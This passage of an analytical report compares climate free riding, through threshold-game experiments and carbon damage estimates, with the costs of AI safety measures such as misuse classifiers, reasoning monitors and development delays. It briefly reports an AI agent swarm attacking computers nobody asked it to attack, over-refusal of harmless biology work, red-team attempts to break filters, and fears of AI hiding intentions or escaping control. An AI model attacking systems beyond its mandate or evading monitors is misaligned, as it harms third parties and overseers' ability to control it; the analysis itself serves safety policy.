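American local governments have mostly behaved as this predicts. Galanis and colleagues cite a study of 15 extreme weather events in the United States, which found that local governments afterwards adopted only policies for adapting to such weather. They also cite accounts that New York City shifted from cutting emissions to sea defences after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. But people who saw no connection between the storm and emissions would have wanted sea defences too, so these cases fit the unclear-harm explanation equally well.

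A study of 85 countries by Otto and colleagues, which Galanis and colleagues also cite, found that the frequency and severity of natural hazards were generally unrelated to improvements in policies for reducing disaster risk. Free riding cannot explain why governments failed to make these improvements, because the benefits would have gone mostly to their own countries. If disasters seldom lead countries to improve even their own defences, short memories and competing priorities may explain more than the behaviour of other states about why disasters have not led to emissions cuts.

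A country also gains more from cutting its own emissions if warming is more harmful. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2026) estimate that 1°C of warming lowers world output by more than 20% in the long run, and that the social cost of carbon exceeds $1,200 a tonne. At $1,200, Nordhaus's formula gives a carbon price of about $300 a tonne for a country with a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share, but only $12 for a country with 1%. Bilal and Känzig conclude that large countries such as the United States would gain by cutting emissions even if no other country did. If they are right, free riding cannot explain why American policy has stayed so weak after so many hurricanes and fires, but doubt about the harm could, as could the power of fossil-fuel companies.

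None of these comparisons can detect a change that happens everywhere at once. If pictures of burning towns in Australia lead governments in Europe and Asia to pass laws too, Australia will not stand out, and a researcher will find no effect. Rowan accepts that climate policy has grown stronger worldwide, and claims only that local weather does not explain when countries adopt it. A single flood also gives a well-informed government very little information about the global climate beyond what is already in IPCC reports. Howe warns that people may not react to future disasters as they have to past ones, because the weather will become more extreme than anything in these studies.

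## How the size and predictability of harm change the incentive to free-ride

If governments knew the exact threshold for a climate catastrophe, or knew that the damage from warming would be very large, some would have less reason to free-ride. Unclear harm can therefore be one reason countries free-ride.

### Treaties to avoid a known threshold

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, added a catastrophe to his earlier model of treaties. Each country still gains a little from every tonne of emissions cut anywhere, but all countries also suffer a large loss if their total cuts fall short of a threshold. If they know the threshold, and the loss is much greater than the cost of avoiding it, they can all sign a treaty and none would gain by leaving it. If the loss is only somewhat greater than the cost, a treaty usually achieves only modest cuts.

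Barrett illustrates this with a game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran with students. Six players had €40 each and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, each had a 90% chance of losing everything. An equal share was €20, but only five of the ten groups reached €120. The players could not communicate, and Barrett thinks a treaty would have solved their problem.

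Suppose five players sign and the sixth refuses. The five can commit to paying €84 in total, leaving the last €36 to the outsider. If the outsider pays, it keeps €4. If it pays nothing, it has a 10% chance of keeping its €40, which is also worth €4 on average. It would have kept €20 as a member, so refusing to sign leaves it worse off. In Barrett's model without a catastrophe, by contrast, a country that left a full treaty gained by it.

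### Four hundred students and a spinning wheel

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. Each group of ten students played one of four versions of a game, with ten groups per version. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. The chips stood for emissions cuts, although the instructions never mentioned the climate. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few, each player lost a further €15 on average.

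In two versions, players knew the group needed 150 chips. In the other two, a computerised wheel determined the number after players had bought their chips, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. The loss was also known in some versions (€15) and random in others (€10 to €20). Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither the proposal nor the pledge was binding.

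| Threshold | Loss | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 8 of 10 | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| Known | Uncertain | 10 of 10 | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| Uncertain | Known | 0 of 10 | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0 of 10 | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Groups avoided catastrophe 18 times in 20 when they knew the threshold, but never when it was uncertain. In each of the two failures with a known threshold, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. With an uncertain threshold, 16 of the 20 groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe. The other four reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%, but catastrophe still occurred in all four when the wheel was spun.

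The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150 chips, an equal share is 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which together cost €6. If the other nine players each buy 15, the tenth can save €6 by buying none, but will lose €15 plus the €0.75 that those chips would have paid back. Buying an equal share therefore leaves that player €9.75 better off than free riding.

When the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and each player also receives €0.05 for every chip bought. An expensive chip therefore costs €1 and is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. If all ten players bought all their chips, each would be €14 better off than if nobody bought any. But any one player could then gain another €8 by not buying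 the expensive chips, so the game is a prisoners' dilemma.

Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, but bought about half as many chips. More than three-quarters of them bought fewer than they had pledged, compared with 2% of players who knew the threshold. Many said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to buy. Most still bought some chips, most commonly just the ten cheap ones. Success fell to zero partly because the first 100 chips did nothing to reduce the risk, so the number of catastrophes makes the drop in effort look larger than it was.

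Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence against the unclear-harm explanation than it first appears, because Barrett and Dannenberg tested only a mild form of this uncertainty. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €6 that a fair share cost, so no player could reasonably doubt that the catastrophe was worth avoiding. Critics of climate science suggested that the damage might be close to zero, and the experiment did not test how people would respond to that possibility.

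### How narrow the uncertainty must be

Scientists may never know the exact threshold for a climate catastrophe, but they might narrow the range. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how far they would have to narrow it in the chip game. If *w* is the width of the range, one more chip within it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*. With a loss of €15, an expensive chip pays for itself only if

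15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1, or *w* ≤ 15.8

In general, countries face a coordination game if the range is no wider than *X*/(*c* − *b*), where *X* is the loss, *c* is the cost of each of the most expensive cuts, and *b* is the benefit every cut brings each country. If the range is wider, they are back in a prisoners' dilemma.

They compared five versions of the game, again with ten groups in each. The average threshold was always 150.

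| Possible thresholds | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | Up to €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down about where the formula predicts, when the range was between 10 and 20 wide. When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that did not make themselves safe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. When it was 140 to 160, no group avoided catastrophe, even though reducing the width from 100 to 20 had removed four-fifths of the uncertainty.

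The formula also shows that a worse catastrophe can offset a less certain threshold. With a range of 100 to 200, a loss of €95 would have made every expensive chip worth buying, provided the other players bought theirs. But doubling the loss from €15 to €30 would have changed nothing, because an expensive chip would still have returned only €0.35 to its buyer. Evidence that a catastrophe would be worse than governments had thought may therefore have no effect on cooperation unless it suggests the catastrophe would be far worse.

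Real thresholds are less favourable to cooperation than the ones in these games. A group that bought 200 chips was completely safe, but nobody can name a level of emissions that is certain to be safe. If the remaining risk declines gradually, the last cuts add less and less safety, and countries have no definite level on which to coordinate. Barrett finds that cooperation then normally collapses, and that how quickly the risk declines makes little difference.

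The incentive to free-ride would disappear if the possible harm were unlimited. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if the probability of disasters doesn't fall fast enough as their size grows, the expected benefit of cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett points out that each country would then have reason to do everything it could, whatever the others did. But Weitzman's result depends on losses having no upper limit. Kenneth Arrow objected that this would mean people put an infinite value on reducing their own risk of death, which they plainly don't.

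### Warnings in the middle of the game

Scientists might learn more about a threshold as the world approaches it. For example, an ice sheet or ocean current may recover more slowly from small disturbances before it collapses. The one-round chip game leaves out the years of weak cooperation that would come before such a warning.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used a ten-round game instead. The 240 players, from the University of Western Australia, formed groups of six. Each player had $40 and would lose 90% of whatever they had left if the group paid in too little. Some groups knew that they needed $120. The others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, but before the sixth round some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

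| What players knew | Average paid in | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The wide warning had no measurable effect. After the narrow warning, players paid in significantly more than players who received no warning. They also seemed more likely to avoid catastrophe, but with only ten groups of each kind, the difference could easily have been due to luck. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning paid in the $132 that would have made them safe, although an equal share of $132 was just $2 more per player than an equal share of $120.

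Uncertainty hurt cooperation much less here than in the chip game. Groups that never learned the threshold still contributed about 85% as much as those that knew it. One likely reason is that the range of possible thresholds started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk. Players could also see over ten rounds who was keeping their promises.

A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 750 adults recruited online and divided into groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens. Every group succeeded when players knew that they had to contribute 100 of their combined 200 tokens to avoid the threshold, but only 64% did when they knew that they had to contribute 150. Knowing the threshold is evidently not enough to ensure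 success when avoiding it requires large contributions, even though each player was still better off contributing an equal share.

Other groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150, then learned halfway through that it was between 145 and 155. They contributed much more from then on, and all of them passed 100 tokens, but only 36% reached 150. Of the groups that knew from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200, 28% reached 150, and the difference was not significant. Hurlstone and colleagues tentatively compare the lower threshold to 2°C of warming and the higher one to 1.5°C, but caution that nobody knows how to match tokens to the real cost of staying within either limit.

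### Student games and states

Uncertainty also made the online sample, whose members were 40 years old on average, less likely to reach a demanding threshold. This suggests that the use of students is not the main weakness of these experiments. The difference between players and governments is more serious. Players spent their own money and learned within the hour whether they had lost it. A minister who closes a coal mine faces angry miners now, while the catastrophe may come long after the minister has retired. Even a precisely known threshold might therefore deter a government less than it deterred the students.

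The order in which parties act also matters. In the chip game, everyone bought at the same moment, so nobody could make up for a player who bought nothing. Suppose instead that one player could openly refuse before the others chose. The other nine could still reach 150 chips by buying nearly 17 each, at a cost of about €7.70 each, and they would prefer that to losing €15. The player who refused would end up €6 better off than if they had bought a fair share. Governments can make similar refusals, since they announce in advance what they will not do. A small country might therefore free-ride even when the threshold is known, because the large ones would not risk catastrophe over its small contribution.

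States are also unequal, and they disagree about who should pay. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Tavoni and others in which three of the six players had to pay in the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. Once all six could choose, the three who had paid nothing, and so had more money left, still paid much less than the others. Groups did far better if they could exchange pledges, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference. The result is encouraging for negotiations between rich and poor countries, though the rich players had held their money only briefly and may have been more willing to give it up than rich countries would be.

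Barrett and Dannenberg see a close resemblance between their groups that faced an uncertain threshold and real governments, which agree on an ambitious goal and then pledge too little to reach it. UNEP's figures show such a gap for the Paris pledges. But countries would also pledge too little if damage rose steadily with warming and there were no threshold, so the resemblance is weak evidence that uncertainty about a threshold holds them back. Fear of an uncertain threshold may even increase contributions. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none.

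### What a tonne costs the United States

Even without a known threshold, a government can compare the cost of its own emissions cuts with the damage they prevent at home. The result depends heavily on the estimate of that damage. *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) estimates the domestic cost of carbon at $226 a tonne for the United States and $216 for the European Union. With the conventional method, its estimates are $22 and $28.

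Conventional studies measure how a country's output changes when it is unusually warm. They remove anything that affected all countries in the same year, so that a world recession does not distort the results. But this also removes any harm that a warm year does everywhere at once. Bilal and Känzig instead compare years in which the whole world was unusually warm or cool, for instance because of El Niño, a volcanic eruption or a change in the sun. They argue that droughts, storms and extreme rain depend more on global ocean and atmospheric conditions than on one country's temperature.

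They first predict each year's global temperature from the years before it and treat the error as a temperature shock. Then they follow output per person for ten years after each shock, using data from 1960 to 2019 and allowing for recessions, oil prices and interest rates. The shocks are small, so they scale the results up to 1°C. A 1°C shock lowers output per person by more than 10% in both the United States and the EU when the effect is largest. Finally, they build these losses into a model of economic growth and calculate the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, discounting the future at 2% a year.

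To see how much a country should cut on its own, they compare the damage with the Environmental Defense Fund's estimates of the cost of American emissions cuts. These cuts would take place gradually between 2024 and 2050, so the damage they prevent counts for slightly less.

| Estimate of damage to the United States | Damage per tonne emitted in 2024 | Damage per tonne, spread over 2024 to 2050 | Share of the economy worth decarbonising alone |
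|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | – | – | 23% |
| Conventional method | $22 | $18 | 30% |
| Global temperature | $226 | $182 | 86% |

Cutting the first 23% of emissions is worthwhile for the US even if warming does no harm, because some clean electricity and transport already costs no more than the alternative. Avoiding harm to the US justifies cutting another seven percentage points on the conventional estimate of that harm, and another 63 on the new one. With the same change in estimate, the share worth cutting in the EU rises from 32% to 84%, although Bilal and Känzig had to assume that European cuts cost the same as American ones.

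If the higher damage estimate is right, an American government that relied on conventional figures would have free-ridden by mistake. It would have stopped at 30% because it believed further cuts mostly benefited foreigners, when cuts up to 86% would have paid for themselves at home. In such a case, free riding and unclear harm are compatible explanations, because the government free-rides only as long as it underestimates the damage.

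### How reliable the estimate is

The latest version of Bilal and Känzig's work on worldwide damage puts the social cost of carbon at $1,207 a tonne, with a wide 95% confidence interval of $399 to $2,015. When applied to a single country's temperature, their method gives $149 a tonne, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Whether the United States gains by acting alone depends on where the true value falls in that interval. The domestic figure of $226 was about a sixth of the social cost that Bilal and Känzig estimated at the time. The same share of $399 is about $66, which is less than the $80 a tonne that they say decarbonisation policies cost on average. At $66, if the cost of cuts rises as steadily as they report, the United States would have reason to decarbonise a little over 40% of its economy alone, which is more than 30% but far below 86%.

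The central estimate has changed with each revision, though not by much compared with the margin of error. Bilal and Känzig put the social cost of carbon at $1,056 a tonne in May 2024 and at $1,367 that November. Their estimate of how much 1°C of warming lowers world output rose from 12% to over 20%. This second increase probably reflects a change in what they report, because the latest version converts the effect of a temporary temperature shock into that of a permanent rise. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the work in 2026.

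The conversion is one of the weaker steps. A warm El Niño year arrives without notice and passes, but global warming is slow and people can prepare for it. Bilal and Känzig let households in their model adjust their saving and investment, but they accept that the model leaves out other changes in behaviour. Their results also imply that world output per person would now be more than 20% higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. They argue that nobody noticed this loss because it built up gradually and was hidden by ordinary economic fluctuations.

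The Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus* called the findings an extreme outlier and the method "somewhat bizarre". It also quoted the climate economist Gernot Wagner, who had no reason to doubt the findings and thought they would make a massive difference if they held up. Being an outlier is a weak objection, because earlier studies mostly used a method that Bilal and Känzig say misses the worldwide effect, but it is a good reason to want someone else to confirm the result.

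Curtin and Burgess (2026) raise a more serious problem in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*. They repeated several prominent studies and found that modest changes in method altered the results a great deal. They argue that historical data cannot establish how temperature affects the economy, because the effect differs between places and changes as countries grow richer. The policy researcher Pielke, in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, reports that Bilal and Känzig's paper was one of the three they re-examined and that a few unusual observations drove the results. Bilal and Känzig say that no particular year drives theirs, and that the estimate holds when they leave out El Niño or volcanic eruptions. They also get similar results from data going back to 1860. These checks answer part of the criticism, but researchers still have only one world to observe, and its economy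 has changed enormously since 1860.

Curtin and Burgess do not deny that carbon emissions do harm, and other kinds of evidence also support the case for harm. Hsiang's *The Global Economic Impact of Climate Change* (2025) reviewed evidence on health, conflict, food, disasters and migration as well as output, and concluded that unchecked warming is likely to do substantial damage overall. But damage of either $149 or $1,207 a tonne could be called substantial, and the case for large unilateral cuts depends on which figure is closer to the truth. The dispute is about the size of the harm, which is the part of legibility on which economists have made the least progress.

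### What greater known harm could change

In the earlier ten-country model, doubling the harm left the largest stable treaty at three members. Countries in that model can cut emissions without limit, so the gap between what they do alone and what would be best for all grows with the harm. A real country can cut no more than all of its emissions, plus whatever carbon dioxide it removes from the air. If it already has reason to cut 86% for its own sake, it has much less left to cut, and so less scope to free-ride. Proof of very great harm could therefore lead large economies to make much of the cuts that a treaty is meant to secure.

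Small countries would still have little reason to act alone. Even if the social cost of carbon is $1,367 a tonne, a country that bears 1% of the world's damage and faces the same costs as the United States would decarbonise only about 27% of its economy. That is hardly more than the 23% that would pay for itself even if climate benefits were ignored. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that decarbonising alone may not be worthwhile for smaller economies.

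Suppose that large economies produce half of the world's emissions and each cuts 85% for its own benefit, while small countries produce the other half and each cuts 27%. Global emissions would fall by 56%. On the conventional estimates of harm, they would fall by only about 27%, so knowing that the harm is greater would roughly double the cuts countries make without a treaty. But at a social cost of $1,367 a tonne, it would be worth eliminating the other 44% too, since even capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air, the most expensive method in the American estimates, starts at about $240 a tonne. Most of the remaining emissions would come from small countries, and better evidence of the damage would give them almost no reason of their own to cut further.

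## What AI safety measures cost

Solar power spread without a binding treaty because it became cheap, while countries have been slower to clean up steel and shipping, where cutting emissions costs more. AI safety measures also vary in cost. Safeguards make an AI system safer while people still build and use it, whereas restraint means delaying, limiting or forgoing the system. If safeguards are enough, making AI safe may be much like replacing CFCs. If the strongest systems also require restraint, it is closer to giving up fossil fuels before they had a cheap replacement.

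### The case for cheap substitution

Substitution means replacing a harmful product with a safer one that does the same job. A chatbot that won't explain how to make nerve gas can write code and summarise reports just as well as one that will, so most customers lose nothing by using it.

Buyers also want some kinds of safety for their own benefit. A company that lets an AI system work on its files does not want the system to delete them or lie about what it did. In 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that people preferred answers from a model trained on human feedback to answers from its earlier model GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The new model was also more truthful.

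Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, believes that competition can spread safety improvements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account and gives no figures for it. It is plausible for practices that a rival can copy easily, but losing a few recruits would hardly persuade a company to give up a year's progress.

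Customer demand gives AI companies little incentive to prevent harm to people other than the customer. A firm that buys an AI system to write software, for example, gains almost nothing from the system's refusal to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Safeguards against such harm are a public good, so companies are more likely to adopt them voluntarily if they cost very little.

### The alignment tax

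The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the capability, money or time lost in making an AI system safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to image-recognition systems, which became less accurate when researchers trained them to resist pictures designed to fool them. Askell and colleagues first studied the tax in language models in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Lin and colleagues later found that training on human feedback could make models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

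*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference between two test scores:

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

Here Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. If safety training lowers the score from 80 to 77, the tax is three points. The 2025 survey treats some loss as inevitable. *SAVeR²* (2026) presents a training method meant to avoid the loss. It counts a tax only if the model's reasoning gets worse, so the tax can be zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, finds that studies of the tax have measured quite different things, and recommends measuring the loss in each case instead of assuming it.

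Test scores also leave out much of the burden of safety measures, such as a larger computing bill, a refused request from a legitimate scientist or a product that comes out two months late.

### What safeguards have cost so far

*Safety Tax* (2025) reports one of the larger measured losses from safety training. The researchers studied models that had become less safe after learning to reason step by step, and trained them again on examples of refusals. The models became safer, but the reasoning accuracy of two of them fell by about 15 percentage points, enough for anyone using them for mathematics to notice.

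The researchers had added safety training to models that were otherwise finished. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead added synthetic text about AI to the material from which a model first learns language. This made models better behaved with only a marginal effect on their general abilities. Other researchers have protected a model's reasoning by freezing the parts most important for it during safety training. The 15-point loss is therefore probably due more to one crude method than to safety training in general.

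The cost of misuse filters has fallen the most. Anthropic's filters, called constitutional classifiers, screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version adds about 1% to computing. For a company that spends $100 million a year on computing to answer users, the filter's annual cost would fall from $23.7 million to about $1 million.

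*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic achieved this. The first version used separate AI models to read every question and answer. The new one begins with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already calculates as it writes. In one example, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a fragment of a word), while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. If the probe finds something suspicious, as it did in about 5.5% of traffic, a second model checks the conversation.

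In a month-long trial, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, presumably some of them correctly. Testers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break it and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous system. At that rate, they would expect to find about four in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The tests are therefore good evidence that the filters became much cheaper without becoming weaker, but only modest evidence that they became stronger.

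A filter with a low average refusal rate can still make a model much less useful to a few users. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns virology, and the filter refuses half of those and no others. It refuses only 0.05% of all requests, but a virologist would find the model nearly useless.

Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model than the one in the trial. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work. It kept the blocks on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reports that a month later, the company said it had stopped misuse that could have supported biological weapons.

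Testing costs little compared with training a leading model. If each of those 1,736 hours had cost $200, the bill would have been about $350,000. The delay is a greater burden. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company should test each new model for at least ten days before its own staff may use it for other work, and that this minimum might rise to 90 days. A short test would miss problems that appear only when many copies of a model work together or when one copy works for a long time.

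Monitoring can also require extra computing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have another model read it for signs of deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computing to do this, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

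### The case that strong systems require restraint

These costs are modest, but the safeguards may not be enough for systems that can hide their intentions or find ways around a filter. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. If so, a company has to wait until researchers know more or do without the model, because spending another 1% on computing can't solve the problem.

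Amodei reached a milder version of this view in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He therefore wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety research can keep up.

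Through restraint, a company can lose revenue, society can lose scientific benefits, and a country can lose its strategic position. Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for safety. He also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a long delay would mean that some patients die waiting. He opposes stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

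### A six-week delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving capabilities to alignment and related work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It kept selling its existing models, so any loss of revenue will come later.

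Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, a quarter of a six-month lead and an eighth of a 12-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimates that the delay will slow AI as a whole much less. In the group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and so do its rivals' projects.

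Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic can lose six weeks on one product without slowing the field much. But if the delay sets the company's research back only a few days, it also shortens its lead by less than Amodei's comparison suggests. The estimate leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves with the time, such as better protection against theft, which could be worth far more than three days.

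Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished a round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage of work on those models. If so, it would have given up almost nothing by delaying.

### Longer delays

Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The table combines their estimates with Lifland's.

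| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Each wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If superintelligence is delayed by about twice the wait, as in the 60-day case, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months. All these figures depend heavily on the assumptions of one model of how AI will speed up AI research. Lifland's estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

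Lifland thinks even a year or two of delay would be too little. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, and the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.

The cost of such a long delay depends mostly on what AI would otherwise have achieved. Let *B* be the benefit that advanced AI would bring each year, *T* the length of the delay in years, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and Δ*p* the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of one. The delay is worthwhile if

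Δ*p* × *L* > *B* × *T*

People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about how long to delay it. If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 100 years of AI's benefits, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points, while a 12-year delay would need to reduce it by more than 12. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would consider a catastrophe much worse than that and accept a longer delay. Someone with an incurable illness might not accept any delay.

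A delay in training can also lose some of its value once it ends. Researchers will still think of better training methods during the delay, so the next model may be a larger jump. For this reason, annawang would delay the use of new models but let training continue.

The cost also depends on who else slows down. A company that waits alone may lose customers to its rivals. If they all wait, each can keep its market position, and the main cost is the delay in AI's benefits and in revenue from new models. Even a slowdown in the United States alone might shrink the US lead over China by less than the length of the delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

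### From cheapest to most expensive

No common unit covers computing bills, lost research and years of delay, so the order in this table is partly a matter of judgement.

| Measure | Cost | Main risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | About 1% more computing, and 0.05% of requests refused in one trial | People using AI to make weapons |
| Testing by outsiders | Thousands of hours of work, and days or weeks before release | Flaws that the developer missed or left out of its reports |
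| Safety training | From almost nothing to 15 points of reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers and disobedient systems |
| Monitoring a model's reasoning | Extra computing, more if the developer has to use a smaller model that reasons for longer | Deception and sabotage by the system |
| Blocking whole fields such as virology | Lost medical research | Biological weapons |
| Delaying one model by six weeks | Later revenue and part of a company's lead | Theft of the model, and poor alignment |
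| Waiting 14 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research | Weeks or months of progress | AI research running ahead of human control |
| Slowing development for many years | Years of scientific and economic benefits, and strategic position if others continue | Losing control of superintelligence |

The cheaper measures work best against risks that developers understand. For example, developers know roughly what a request for help with a nerve agent looks like, so they can train a filter to recognise it. The most expensive measures delay systems that nobody knows how to show are safe, to give researchers time to find out how. A reliable safety test could therefore remove some of that cost.

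### How far the comparison with ozone chemicals holds

Commenters in a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum thread started by Dlal disagreed about how well ozone compares to AI. One called ozone an exceptionally easy problem because a few companies owned a small number of plants and could easily replace the chemicals. Another replied that AI is concentrated too, since a handful of companies in one country build the leading models. Having few companies makes a rule easier to enforce, but it does not give them a substitute for their product.

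Current chatbots largely have a safe substitute, since a model with a good filter does nearly everything that an unfiltered one does, though it is less useful to some biologists. For systems that might escape human control, nobody has shown that a safe version exists. One might still be found, as chemical companies found many CFC substitutes only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. But chemists could test whether a new refrigerant cooled a refrigerator and whether it contained the chlorine that destroys ozone. If Westover is right, AI researchers have no comparable test for a dangerously capable model, so a company could spend years on a substitute without knowing whether it had succeeded.

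Buyers would find a model's safety even harder to check. A customer can try a few hundred requests to see which ones a model refuses, but can't tell how it would behave in a rare situation or once it had a chance to escape supervision. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's strongest models omit the reasoning by default. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' safety, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

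Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do so. Buyers could then rely on the evaluators, as refrigerator buyers relied on regulators, but they would have no more reason than before to pay for safety that mostly protects other people. The evaluators' access would also let a government check whether companies were obeying a rule.

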